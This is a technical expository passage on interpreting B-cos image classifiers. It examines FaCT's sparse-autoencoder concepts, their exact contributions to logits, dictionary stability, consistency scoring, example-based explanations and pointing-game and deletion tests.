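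The encoder and decoder can both use the three directions from the example. An image that contains only wheels then gives activations of 0, 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is perfect. If snow and wheels are both present, the layer's output is (0.5, 0.87), the encoder returns 0.5 for each, and the decoder returns the vector at only half its length. A trained encoder may do better, but some error usually remains.

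Representing a signal as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary is a much older idea than SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces it to work on vision in neuroscience and to signal processing in the 1990s. Conventional methods search for the best entries separately for every vector, which takes too long for modern language models, whereas an SAE's encoder finds them in a single step.

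Parchami-Araghi and colleagues start with B-cos versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and a small vision transformer, all already trained on ImageNet, and keep their weights fixed. They run the training images through a network and collect activation vectors from one layer, which has a vector for every position in a grid over the image. Because the full set would be very large, they sample positions, favouring those that contributed more to the predicted class.

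The researchers train a TopK SAE on these vectors. It keeps only the largest few activations at each position and sets the others to zero. The SAEs they chose have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and keep 16 or 32 of them at each position, except at an early transformer layer, where the researchers kept 64 because smaller numbers lowered the accuracy too much.

Finally, they insert the SAE into the network. The encoder turns each activation vector into concept activations, the decoder rebuilds the vector, and the later layers receive only the rebuilt version. The image can then affect the logits only through the concepts. With earlier methods such as CRAFT, which factorises a layer's activations after training, the network still predicts from the original activations, so researchers need a further procedure to estimate the importance of each concept.

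An ordinary SAE adds a learned constant in its encoder and another in its decoder. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed both, for the same reason that B-cos layers have no biases.

Some SAEs learned concepts that were active on more than 60% of the activation vectors, and at early layers a few were active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts store the average activation, which a bias would otherwise supply. If so, they substitute for the missing bias, as image edges did in some B-cos networks. When choosing between SAEs that performed similarly, the researchers preferred those with fewer such concepts and fewer "dead" concepts, which never activate. The contributions of the always-active concepts are exact, but they reveal little about what distinguishes one image from another.

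### From pixels to concepts to logits

Let F̂_p be the rebuilt vector at position p, and z_pk the activation of concept k there. The later layers are dynamic-linear, so for a class c they amount to one weight vector t_p per position, and the logit is the sum of t_p·F̂_p over all positions. Since F̂_p is the sum of z_pk d_k over the concepts,

logit = Σ_k Σ_p (t_p·d_k) z_pk.

The concept contribution of k is the inner sum over positions. A concept contributes more if it is strongly active, or if its direction aligns with the class's weights where it is active. The weights t_p depend on the whole rebuilt layer through the cosines in later layers, so the same concept at the same strength can contribute different amounts in two images.

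A similar calculation connects concepts to pixels. The encoder either passes a value on or sets it to zero. If s_pk is 1 when concept k survives at position p and 0 when it does not, then

z_pk = s_pk e_k·F_p = s_pk e_k·(M_p(x)x),

where F_p is the original activation vector and M_p(x) is the frozen linear map from the pixels to that position. Summing over positions gives the concept activation as a sum of pixel contributions. In effect, the encoder adds one more layer to the B-cos network, and its 1s and 0s are further frozen factors. The map shows which pixels raised the value of a concept that survived, but not how close other concepts came to displacing it.

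A pixel's share of a concept's activation can differ from its share of the concept's contribution to a class. Suppose a wheel concept has an activation of 1 at each of two positions, and the class weights at these positions are 2 and 0. Each position supplies half of the activation, but the first supplies all of the contribution. A contribution map multiplies the activation at each position by its class weight before tracing it back to the pixels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues saw no distinguishable difference between the two kinds of map in their experiments, and they show activation maps throughout.

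With SAEs at two layers, the same calculation works for a late concept in place of the class. The class's weights are replaced with the frozen map from the early layer to the late concept. The late concept's activation is then a sum of contributions from the early concepts, because everything that reaches it has passed through the earlier SAE.

The main example is a photograph of a school bus. An early concept that responds to yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. A late concept responds to wheels. In Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' slides, the images that activate it most include a moving van, a jeep, a fire engine and a golf cart. An early concept for curves contributes 2.9% of this wheel concept's activation. The trace shows the intermediate steps and how much each contributes, which a heat map over the bus does not.

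The early concepts together account for the whole logit, and so do the late ones, so the shares for yellow and wheels overlap and cannot be added. Multiplying the curve's 2.9% by the wheel's share of the logit gives the curve's contribution through wheels only if the class gives the same weight to every position where the wheel concept is active, or if the curve supplies the same fraction of the wheel concept's activation at each of them. The shares are also small. Even yellow, which seems an obvious cue for a school bus, accounts for less than a twentieth of the logit, and explaining the whole logit would require many more concepts.

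The number of concepts active in an image depends on the layer. The limit of 16 or 32 applies to each position in the layer's grid. In the usual ResNet-50 layout, the last block has a 7 by 7 grid, so a limit of 16 allows up to 784 different concepts in one image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues find that networks with more active concepts per image are more accurate, and that earlier layers need more of them to reach the same accuracy. For a single class, far fewer concepts account for 80% of the positive contributions.

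Inserting an SAE reduces accuracy and speed slightly. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on ImageNet in all the chosen networks, and by less than one point on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. The original B-cos DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images. With an SAE it took 108 to 112 seconds, depending on the layer, which adds less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

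### Whether the concepts are the network's own

The sums hold for any dictionary without biases, so they cannot show that a particular dictionary contains the concepts the network uses. In a layer with n neurons, any n perpendicular unit vectors and their opposites can serve as the concepts. The decoder then rebuilds every activation vector perfectly, the accuracy does not change, and the contributions add up to the logit. There are infinitely many such dictionaries, including one made from the neurons themselves. With any of them, the later layers would receive only concepts, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues can rightly say of their own later layers.

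The choice of dictionary changes how much each concept contributes. Suppose a layer with two neurons holds (1, 1), and a class gives both neurons a weight of 1, so the logit is 2. If the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for "yellow" and (0, 1) for "vehicle", each concept contributes half of the logit. If it has the single direction (0.71, 0.71) for "yellow vehicle", that concept contributes all of it, and yellow does not appear. In both cases the contributions add up exactly to the logit. The 4.3% for yellow in the school-bus trace likewise depends on which other concepts the dictionary contains.

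Work on dictionaries chosen in advance shows the same thing with a real classifier. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) place the dictionary in front of the network, so its entries are patterns in the input. For handwritten digits, they tried 800 patterns learned from the data and about 10,000 Gabor filters, which are striped patches defined by a formula. The learned patterns rebuilt the images with about half the error of the Gabor filters. With the paper's attribution methods, the scores add up to the classifier's output for either dictionary, so the sum isn't evidence that the classifier learned the patterns in the dictionary. Schnake and colleagues don't claim that it did. They chose the patterns because people can understand them and because the same patterns can be used to compare different models.

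FaCT's dictionary differs from the perpendicular directions in its sparsity. In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT allows 16 active concepts at a position, while the perpendicular directions could need 2,048. If the superposition hypothesis is right and the network combines a few features at a time, a dictionary that rebuilds the activations from so few concepts might have to find those features.

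Korznikov and colleagues tested this inference on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active concepts. When all the features were equally common, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The TopK SAE, the kind FaCT uses, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

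This result gives some support for choosing TopK, but not for treating a good reconstruction as proof. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, whereas wheels and windscreens tend to occur together in real images.

The second part of the study used two language models whose true features are unknown (mainly Gemma 2 2B). Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions whose weights were partly random. One version came close to the normal SAEs on every measure. It scored 0.79 against their 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for how well short descriptions predict when a concept activates, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing concepts. The researchers conclude that good scores on the standard measures do not prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

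Their conclusion is fair, but the best-performing version is only partly random. Its decoder directions could move during training as long as their cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Each could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to gain a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. Its encoder was trained without constraints. Versions with a fully fixed encoder or decoder did clearly worse, scoring about 0.6 on both reconstruction and editing. Random dictionaries therefore do surprisingly well, but they do not match trained ones.

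Evidence from images is more favourable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares concepts from SAEs applied to CLIP activations with human labels for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Scores for how well the concepts matched the labels dropped markedly when an untrained SAE replaced the trained one or random activations replaced the real ones. One existing measure failed this check and gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. A suitable measure can therefore distinguish a trained image SAE from an untrained one, but agreement with human labels does not show that the network uses the concepts.

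Rocchi and colleagues propose a related test. They take directions that a model has learned from human labels and ask whether a few SAE concepts, added together with positive weights, can rebuild them. If no such combination can, there is reason to doubt the SAE. They acknowledge that labelled concepts reflect human choices and are only a partial reference. For example, a classifier may well depend on a texture that nobody thought to label.

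A dictionary can also be learned from neurons' effects on the output instead of their activity. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) trains an autoencoder on each channel's contribution to the output, and its patterns reproduce these contributions with an average R² of 0.85. In a B-cos network, the autoencoder could be trained on the exact contributions t_cj a_j. FaCT takes a small step in this direction by sampling more training vectors from positions that contribute to the predicted class, but its SAE must still reconstruct activations, whether or not later layers use them. A dictionary of contributions would be closer to what the network uses on the training images. However, the contributions would still be computed with frozen factors, and many dictionaries might again fit about equally well.

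The claim that a concept belongs to the network needs evidence beyond the sum of contributions. FaCT uses consistency measures, deletion tests and a user study. It also acknowledges the continuing debate about SAEs, and argues that exact contributions make its method a good setting for comparing ways to train them.

### The modified network and the original

FaCT explains the logits that the network computes from the reconstructed activations. The original B-cos network computes its logits from the activations themselves, so when the reconstruction is imperfect, FaCT's explanation is exact for a slightly different network.

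Let F be the original activation vector, F̂ the rebuilt one, and t(F) and t(F̂) the corresponding frozen weights to a class. The difference between the two logits is

t(F)·F − t(F̂)·F̂ = t(F)·(F − F̂) + (t(F) − t(F̂))·F̂.

The first term is the part of the original logit that came from whatever the SAE dropped. The second term arises because the later layers compute different cosines for the rebuilt vector, so even the part that the SAE kept gets different weights. In network Q, the last unit receives (1.8, 3.2) and returns 3.405. If an SAE kept only the second value, the unit would receive (0, 3.2) and return 1.6, which is 1.805 less. The dropped value contributed 1.226 of that difference. The other 0.579 comes from the change of cosine, which lowers the second value's contribution from 2.179 to 1.6 even though the value is still 3.2.

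Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid much of this objection by presenting FaCT as a new model rather than as an explanation of an existing one. A hospital that used FaCT to classify its scans would be using the same network that the concept contributions describe. The remaining objection is that FaCT is less accurate, and a loss of less than three points is small. For someone who wants to explain an existing B-cos network, however, a small difference in accuracy is weak evidence that FaCT works the same way. Accuracy could fall by three points because three images in a hundred went from right to wrong, or because eight went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Two networks that give the same answer can also reach it through different contributions.

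One can also keep the original prediction by counting the reconstruction error as a separate term. Schnake and colleagues do this for dictionaries of input patterns. They warn that a lossy reconstruction can change both the prediction and the strategy behind it, so for each input they add a final dictionary entry equal to the part of the input that the other entries don't reconstruct. The classifier then receives exactly the original input.

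The same step works inside a B-cos network. Writing F as F̂ plus an error vector splits the original logit into the concept contributions, computed with the original weights t(F), and one contribution from the error. This split is exact for the original network, but nobody knows what the error term represents, and if it is large the explanation is incomplete. Circuit research on language models includes similar terms, called error nodes. FaCT removes the error term by changing the network.

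The remaining option is to train the dictionary to preserve predictions as well as activations. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) factorise a layer's activations into concepts and penalise the KL divergence between the classifier's predicted probabilities on the original and factorised activations. They prove that keeping this divergence small limits how much the predictions change. A similar penalty could be added to a FaCT model. It would probably improve accuracy by bringing the two networks' predictions closer together, but it wouldn't guarantee that both networks compute them in the same way.

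### Different dictionaries from different runs

An SAE starts from random weights, and its designer chooses the number of concepts and how many may be active. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in these choices can produce very different dictionaries with a similar reconstruction error. If two SAEs divide the same school-bus logit into different concepts, it is hard to argue that either set contains the concepts the network uses.

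Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured this for DenseNet-121. They trained SAEs of the same size that kept 8, 16 or 32 concepts per position, and compared each pair using a stability score from earlier work by others. The score is the average cosine between the two dictionaries' directions after the best possible matching, so identical dictionaries score 1. It was 0.76 for an early layer and 0.70 for the last layer. They also saw many concepts recur across settings, and across architectures at a similar depth.

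A cosine of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Because the score is an average, most concepts may have rotated by about that much, or many may have hardly changed while others had no counterpart. The second case would be much better for FaCT, because a user could use only the concepts that recur.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe their scores as on a par with the 0.5 that the earlier work found for TopK SAEs. The comparison is loose because the earlier work varied the random start, while they varied the sparsity setting, and the models, layers and datasets also differed. Their scores therefore don't show how much a FaCT dictionary would change if retrained with the same settings.

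FaCT needs stable activations as well as stable directions, because a concept's contribution is its activation times a weight. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts an SAE as identifiable only if independent training runs on unlimited data lead to approximately the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the concepts. It notes that in practice dictionaries are sometimes fairly stable when the activations are not. For example, if a dictionary contains "yellow", "vehicle" and "yellow vehicle", two encoders could use the same three directions and still divide the logit differently. One could attribute half of it to "yellow" and the other none.

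One reply is that both accounts can be correct, since each is exact for the network that contains its SAE, even though they divide the computation into different concepts. That is a good defence of the arithmetic, but people who read that yellow contributed 4.3% will usually take it as a fact about the classifier, not about one of several possible dictionaries. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead expect better SAEs to help, and point to archetypal SAEs, which tie the dictionary's directions to activations in the training data to make the directions more stable. Until then, the safest figures are those that change little when someone retrains the SAE from a different random start and repeats the trace.

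## What inspection of trained B-cos networks shows

To find out what a neuron or a concept responds to, researchers collect the images that activate it most and draw its input map on each. If a neuron's top images all show bicycles, it might be responding to the wheels, the frame or the road. The map narrows this down by showing which pixels the neuron's output came from. Most of what we know about the inside of trained B-cos networks comes from looking at maps like these.

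### Neurons and directions in a DenseNet

Böhle and colleagues (2022) examined a B-cos DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet. They chose neurons from among those with the highest activations on the validation images and drew each neuron's row of the frozen map in the same way as the class pictures. They found some neurons that responded to curves in layer 38, neurons for hands, wheels, faces and eyes in layer 87, and one for streetcars in layer 120. The wheels and faces varied in colour, size and pose, so these neurons weren't matching a single fixed template. B-cos versions of ResNet, VGG and Inception also had simple patterns in early layers and more complex ones in later layers.

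The paper shows five neurons from layer 87, each with the seven images that activate it most and maps for the next 30. Böhle and colleagues also checked 100 images per neuron by hand and found that the maps reliably highlighted the pattern they had named. This check is more careful than showing selected examples, but it covers only the images that activate a neuron most. A neuron that responds to wheels in its top 100 images can also respond moderately to something else in thousands of others.

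The 2023 paper uses directions instead of single neurons. Böhle and colleagues took the activation vector at one position in one image and scaled it to length one to get a direction. They then used the frozen map from that layer to the logits to measure how much the direction contributed. They picked examples from the directions that contributed most and looked for other images that activated them strongly. In layer 87 they found directions for bike wheels, red bird beaks and faces with headgear, and in later layers they found directions for neck braces and parachutes.

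Choosing by contribution is better than choosing by activation, since a neuron can be very active without affecting the predicted class. But each direction is a copy of the network's response to one patch of one photograph. If that patch contained a red beak against green leaves, the direction may partly represent the leaves.

In both papers, early layers have simpler patterns than late ones, but the distinction between simple and complex is imprecise. The 2023 paper gives eyes in layer 39 as an example of a low-level pattern, while the 2022 paper presents eyes in layer 87 as a semantic concept.

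The 2022 paper's method of selecting these examples favours readable pictures. It takes the most active neurons and then the images that activate them most. Because a B-cos unit's output grows with alignment, these tend to be the best-aligned cases, where freezing the cosines also does the least harm. The pictures are good evidence that such neurons exist, but they don't show how common those neurons are.

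Böhle and colleagues found several neurons that responded to watermarks. They inspected the 500 highest activations of one of them, neuron 341, and found that it consistently responded to text in the image or laid over it. Those images came from only a fraction of the 1,000 classes, so a watermark is a useful clue to the class even though it has nothing to do with the object. Even one such neuron matters to anyone who wants a classifier to recognise objects, however many other neurons are uninterpretable. The skewed distribution shows that the neuron carries information about the class. Finding out how much the network relies on it would require measuring the neuron's contribution to the logits, or removing the text and running the network again.

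Fine detail in the maps is harder to interpret. When Böhle and colleagues compared several architectures on the same photographs, the maps mostly covered the same regions, but the ResNet maps had a grid pattern and the vision transformer maps were much sparser. They attribute the grid to the way ResNets reduce an image's resolution between layers. The grid is part of the exact map, but a viewer could easily mistake it for a texture the network had detected on the object.

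### How varied FaCT's concepts are

FaCT has thousands of concepts per layer, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could measure how concepts are distributed as well as show examples. They measured the concepts' size and how widely they are shared across classes.

A concept's size is measured as the number of pixels needed to cover 80% of its positive contributions, averaged over images. Sizes vary widely in every layer examined. A concept from a late layer of DenseNet responds to bike helmets and covers few pixels, while one from an early layer of the vision transformer responds to wooden textures and covers many. This variation is a problem for methods such as CRAFT, which look for concepts in patches of fixed size.

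To measure sharing, they add up a concept's activation over all images of each class and divide by the total, which gives a share p(l) for each class l. The label entropy is then

H = −Σ_l p(l) log p(l).

A concept active in only one class has an entropy of 0. The entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 if its activation is split evenly between two classes, and log 1000 ≈ 6.9 if it is spread evenly over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Even in the last layers, FaCT's concepts vary widely in how many classes share them. A "fox head" concept occurs in just two classes, whereas "animal eyes", "fur" and "white shirt" occur in many. In DenseNet, an earlier layer has a larger proportion of widely shared concepts.

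Entropy depends only on the labels of the images, not on what the concept responds to in them, so high entropy alone does not show that a concept is shared in a useful sense. A concept that responds to fur in some images and to wheels in others would have high entropy, as would one that is active in every image.

The examples also suggest that concepts don't always become more complex in later layers. The early DenseNet concepts include small animal legs as well as red dots, curves and tiles, and the late ones include plain red surfaces as well as baby faces and shorelines. On the bird dataset CUB, a middle layer of a ResNet had concepts for heads, beaks, legs and tails that several species shared, while an earlier layer had more concepts for backgrounds such as branches and water. A bird classifier with background concepts may be using habitat as a clue, which is worth testing if the classifier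 has to work on birds in cages.

### The C² consistency score

A concept is consistent if it responds to the same kind of thing in every image. Earlier work measured consistency by comparing concept maps with object parts that people had outlined. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that the outlines left out many of FaCT's concepts, such as a ship's mast, the white blaze on a dog's face, or the grass behind an animal. Even a perfectly consistent grass concept would fail this test because nobody had outlined the grass.

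Their C² score replaces the outlines with features from DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained without labels. DINOv2 turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, and similar-looking parts of different images tend to get similar vectors. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use another network, LoftUp, to enlarge this grid to the image's resolution, and subtract the average vector over the dataset. They then calculate the score in three steps.

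1. For each image in which the concept is active, they average the DINOv2 vectors over all pixels, weighting each pixel by its share of the concept's input map. If the map covers a helmet, the result mostly describes the helmet.
2. They compute the cosine between the averages for every pair of different images, and weight each pair by how strongly the concept is active in both. The weighted sum is the concept's consistency.
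3. They average the consistency over all concepts and subtract the consistency of a "random concept", which has a random map on every image.

If S_I is image I's share of the concept's total activation and E_I is the average vector from the first step, the consistency is the sum of S_I S_J cos(E_I, E_J) over all pairs with I ≠ J. Because the sum leaves out pairs of an image with itself, even a perfect concept scores slightly below 1, and one that is equally active in ten images scores at most 0.9. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use the top 5% of a concept's activating images, or at least ten where that many exist, and drop concepts that are active in fewer than five images.

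They compare FaCT's concepts with the individual channels (neurons) of the original B-cos networks. The table shows the scores they report.

| Network and layer | Dataset | B-cos channels | FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, block 4 of 4 | ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, block 3 of 4 | ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, block 3 of 4 | CUB | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, block 4 of 4 | CUB | 0.32 | 0.58 |

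FaCT's concepts also scored higher than those of CRAFT and of a method that uses a network's channels as concepts. Both of these methods ran on conventional networks, so the difference in scores may partly come from the network. FaCT's concepts scored much higher than B-cos channels too, and that comparison is less confounded.

Over the whole of ImageNet, the random concept's consistency was 0.0005, so subtracting this baseline from the scores of shared concepts changes almost nothing. Within a single class it averaged 0.40, because DINOv2 gives similar vectors to photographs of the same kind of object even when the maps are random. The researchers therefore subtract the within-class baseline for methods with separate concepts for each class, like CRAFT.

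FaCT's dictionary is shared, but some of its concepts respond to only one or two classes. By this arithmetic, a FaCT concept active in only one class, with maps placed at random, would score about 0.40, above the table's average of 0.37. Some of the gain over channels could therefore come from concepts being more class-specific rather than from their maps highlighting the same thing each time. This is unlikely to explain all of the gain, since concepts such as "helmet" and "muzzle" score highly although many classes share them. A stricter baseline would keep the images in which each concept is active and randomise only the maps.

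### A basketball image misread as volleyball

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used shared concepts to investigate why a DenseNet-121 with FaCT concepts in its last block classified a picture of a basketball game as volleyball. They first drew the ordinary B-cos maps for the two logits. These showed which parts of the picture contributed to each class, but not why the network had confused the two classes.

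They then split both logits into concept contributions and picked six concepts from the top twelve for each logit. Four contributed to both classes, and the researchers call these "ball", "jerseys", "person with shirt" and "limbs". A fifth contributed only to volleyball and a sixth only to basketball. The overlap is already visible in the images that most activate the jersey concept, which include both volleyball and basketball games.

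For comparison, CRAFT applied to the same picture with a ResNet-50 gave readable concepts for each class, including what looks like a floor concept for volleyball and another for basketball. CRAFT learns its concepts separately for each class, so its output doesn't connect the two floor concepts. A dictionary shared across classes shows directly that a single concept supports both.

This explains why both logits were high, which the input maps could not. It doesn't fully explain why volleyball won, because a concept that adds the same amount to both logits doesn't change the difference between them. Suppose the ball adds 3 to each logit and the jerseys add 2, while the volleyball concept adds 2 to the volleyball logit and the basketball concept adds 1 to the basketball logit. Volleyball then wins by 7 to 6, and the difference of 1 comes entirely from the last two concepts.

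To find the cause of the error, one should subtract one logit's contributions from the other's, concept by concept. The differences add up exactly to the gap between the logits. In the 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues do this pixel by pixel for ambiguous images, subtracting the second most likely class's contribution map from the most likely class's and colouring the result by sign. FaCT's example omits negative evidence and gives each contribution as a percentage of the positive contributions to its own logit, so equal percentages can be different amounts. Even a complete list of differences would not show whether the network would have been right if the players had worn different shirts, because changing the shirts would also change the frozen factors.

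### Image edges as evidence for every class

Some B-cos networks used image edges as a substitute for biases, a mistake that was harder to see than the previous one because it affected every class. Böhle and colleagues found that the maps for a ResNet-18 highlighted the edges, often the top one, on every sample they looked at. The top edge contributes to the "goldfish" logit, but it contributes about as much to every other class, so a viewer who sees only the goldfish map would wrongly conclude that the network identifies goldfish by that edge.

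Subtracting the average logit over all classes made the object visible again. This is the same as subtracting the frozen map's average row from each of its rows, so the corrected maps are also exact.

An example with three classes shows how the correction moves credit between the edge and the object. In this example, the edge raises every logit, and the object lowers the logits of the wrong classes.

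| | Right class | First wrong class | Second wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the edge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Contribution of the object | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Logit | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Edge, after subtracting the average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object, after subtracting the average | 10 | −5 | −5 |

The original map for the right class gives all the credit to the edge, while the corrected map gives it all to the object. Both maps add up to 10, because the average logit happens to be zero. The corrected map is easier to understand, but it presents evidence against the wrong classes as evidence for the right one. Someone who saw only that map would miss the unusual way this network classifies.

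The maps revealed a problem, but its mechanism was inferred by comparing the classes. Böhle and colleagues suspected that the loss was the cause, because it rewards very negative logits for the wrong classes. The success of their new training target supports this account. One could test the mechanism directly by painting over the edges in the original network's input and checking whether all the logits fell together.

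### Explaining by resemblance to training images

Viewers still have to interpret the concepts. Two other designs built on B-cos networks explain a prediction by pointing to similar training images instead of naming concepts.

*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the last feature layer of a B-cos network. For each class, it selects the features with the highest mutual information with that class, meaning those whose values best indicate whether an image belongs to it. To classify a new image, COMiX finds the training image with the most similar feature vector and takes its class as a provisional label. Then, for each of the features selected for that class, it finds the training images with the closest values. The final prediction is the majority vote of these images' labels. The explanation is a set of paired maps, each pair showing where a feature's value came from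 in the new image and in a matching training image.

COMiX decides by this vote, so the training images it shows are part of how it reaches its decision. But two images match on a feature if they give it nearly the same value, and different patterns can do that. If a feature responds to both wheels and coiled snakes, a wheel in one photograph could match a snake in another. The paired maps would let a viewer notice this, which is an advantage over showing the photographs alone. The maps are less informative about the provisional label, which comes from comparing all the features at once and determines which features are used in the vote.

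Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that their explanations are sufficient, meaning that two images with the same explanation get the same prediction. The proof assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional label. Since the explanation includes the training images, whose labels are the votes, the result is nearly true by definition. The proof does not show that the matching regions look alike to a person.

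SIC, first released under the name WASUP, compares whole images instead of single features. Wolf and colleagues use a B-cos network to turn each image into one vector with no negative entries. They cluster the vectors of each class's training images and keep the image nearest to each cluster's centre as a support image. The vectors of these images are the support vectors. To score a class, SIC computes a B-cos similarity between the new image's vector and each of the class's support vectors, divides each similarity by a constant called the temperature, and adds the results and a fixed bias. A user sees the similarity scores, a map of the new image, and a map of each support image.

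SIC uses the same support images for every prediction, so a developer can inspect them before using the model. An ordinary B-cos network has no such fixed set of examples. If the map for a support image of a dog highlighted the owner's hand, that would be a warning about every future prediction for that class.

The support maps are less reliable for explaining a particular match, because each one shows what produced the whole support vector. Suppose a support vector is (3, 4), where the first entry comes from a dog's head and the second from its legs. The support map attributes 64% of the total contribution to the legs. If the new photograph shows only a head and has the vector (5, 0), the similarity comes entirely from the head. A user comparing the two maps would see the legs highlighted in the support image and might think they contributed to the match. COMiX avoids this by drawing both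 maps for the same feature.

In early experiments, Wolf and colleagues also found negative contributions in the corners of their support maps. They concluded that the network was using the corners to lower its similarity scores because the temperature was too low, and retraining with a higher temperature helped. As with the edges in the ResNet-18, the maps showed the problem, but the researchers had to retrain the network to support their explanation of it.

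### Selection, names and the choice of judge

FaCT's evidence is less selective than that of the earlier papers, because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew concepts at random from different ranges of the C² score and included some inconsistent ones. They acknowledge that some concepts remain uninterpretable and that nobody knows whether a network without them could perform as well. But the basketball case is a single image with six concepts that the researchers picked, so it shows what a shared dictionary can reveal about a mistake, but not how often it does.

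People chose these names by looking at the pictures. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tried naming the six basketball concepts automatically with CLIP-Dissect, which matches a concept to the word whose activation pattern in CLIP is most similar. They kept the best of the top three words for each concept. "Balls" and "jerseys" agreed with the researchers' own labels, but the concept they had called "person with shirt" became "rugby", and "limbs" became "flexible".

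The name given to a concept doesn't affect its contributions, but it can change the conclusion drawn from them. If a concept called "rugby" contributes to the volleyball logit, the network seems to have confused a third sport with the other two. If the concept is called "person with shirt", the same contribution looks harmless. One way to check a name is to use it to predict which new images will activate the concept, including images for which the candidate names give different predictions, such as a person in a plain shirt in an office.

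The C² score does not require concepts to be named, but it depends on what DINOv2 treats as similar. A person would see a concept for yellow that is active on buses, lemons and canaries as consistent, but it would score low if DINOv2 represents those images mainly by the kind of object they contain. Some low scores may therefore belong to good concepts for colours or textures. The score also depends on how the features are processed. LoftUp gave all its vectors something in common, so before the researchers subtracted the average vector, a point on a broom in one photograph looked similar to unrelated points in others. The score did agree with human ratings in FaCT's user study, although Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that DINOv2's limits for different kinds of concepts still need study and that a better alternative may exist.

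## What deletion tests and tests with known answers show

Two kinds of test rely less than inspection does on a viewer recognising what a map or concept shows. In a test with a known answer, researchers build an input in which they know where the evidence for each class lies, then check whether the explanation points there. In a deletion test, they remove whatever the explanation ranks highest, run the network again and measure how far the output falls.

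Most of these tests measure whether a map points to the right pixels, tokens or nodes. A map can do that without identifying the internal parts that matter. For example, P and Q compute their outputs differently but have the same map at (3, 4), apart from a constant factor, so the map would locate the evidence equally well in both. The evidence on internal parts comes mainly from a test that deletes FaCT's concepts.

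### Locating an image in a grid

In the grid pointing game, Böhle and colleagues arrange nine images of different classes in a three-by-three grid and run the network on the whole grid. For each class, they compute the contribution map of its logit and measure what share of the positive contributions falls in the cell containing that class. A map that spread its contributions evenly would score about 11%. They use 500 grids, made from images that the network classifies correctly and most confidently.

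Vision transformers need a different version of the test, because attention connects every part of the grid with every other part. The researchers use two-by-two grids and apply the network to overlapping windows, each the size of one image. Four of the nine windows contain a single image, so the procedure itself helps keep the classes apart.

The table gives average scores from the journal version of 2024.

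| Network | Even spread | B-cos map | Integrated Gradients, same network | Integrated Gradients, conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 11% | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 11% | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| Vision transformer (base size) | 25% | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| The same with four convolutional layers in front | 25% | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

On DenseNet-121, now an old classifier, the B-cos map scores 41.2 points more than Integrated Gradients does on the same network. Exactness can't explain this advantage, because with an all-zero baseline Integrated Gradients also divides the whole logit of a bias-free network among the pixels.

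The two methods differ in how they treat the cosines. If a convolutional network has no biases and its normalisation scales are fixed, doubling the input doubles the output. The gradient is then constant along the path from zero to the input, so Integrated Gradients reduces to the gradient times the input. This gradient is computed by letting the cosines vary instead of holding them fixed.

Some of the gap may also come from the way the game counts. Suppose the right cell contributes +10, and each of the other eight cells contains +5 in some pixels and −5 in others. The eight cells add nothing to the logit, but the map scores only 10/50 = 20%, because the game ignores the negative contributions. Böhle and colleagues smooth nearly all the maps over 15 by 15 pixels first, which lets neighbouring contributions of opposite sign cancel. A method that produces large contributions of both signs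 can still lose points for evidence that has no net effect. (Someone looking at the map would see those specks too, so the penalty isn't unreasonable.)

A high score doesn't show that a map is accurate within a cell, because the game doesn't check where in the cell the contributions fall. A map that covered the right cell uniformly would score 100%. GradCAM, which explains only part of a network and draws a much coarser map, also did well. Even an accurate map can lose points. If a grid contains a husky and a wolf, the husky's fur may really add to the wolf logit, and a map that showed this would score lower. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they counted only the 2.5% of pixels with the largest contributions, the scores rose, so the contributions in the wrong cells are mostly small.

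### Deleting tokens and mixing texts

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on B-cos BERT, using news articles sorted by topic (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and posts labelled for hate speech (HateXplain).

Their first deletion measure, comprehensiveness, masks the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The second, sufficiency, masks all the other tokens instead. If the explanation is good, the probability should then fall little or not at all. The researchers repeat both with 10% to 90% of the tokens, in steps of 10%, and average the results. They also adapt the pointing game to text by joining passages from different classes and measuring what share of the positive attribution falls in the right passage. A score of 50 on this test means that the explanation doesn't distinguish between the classes.

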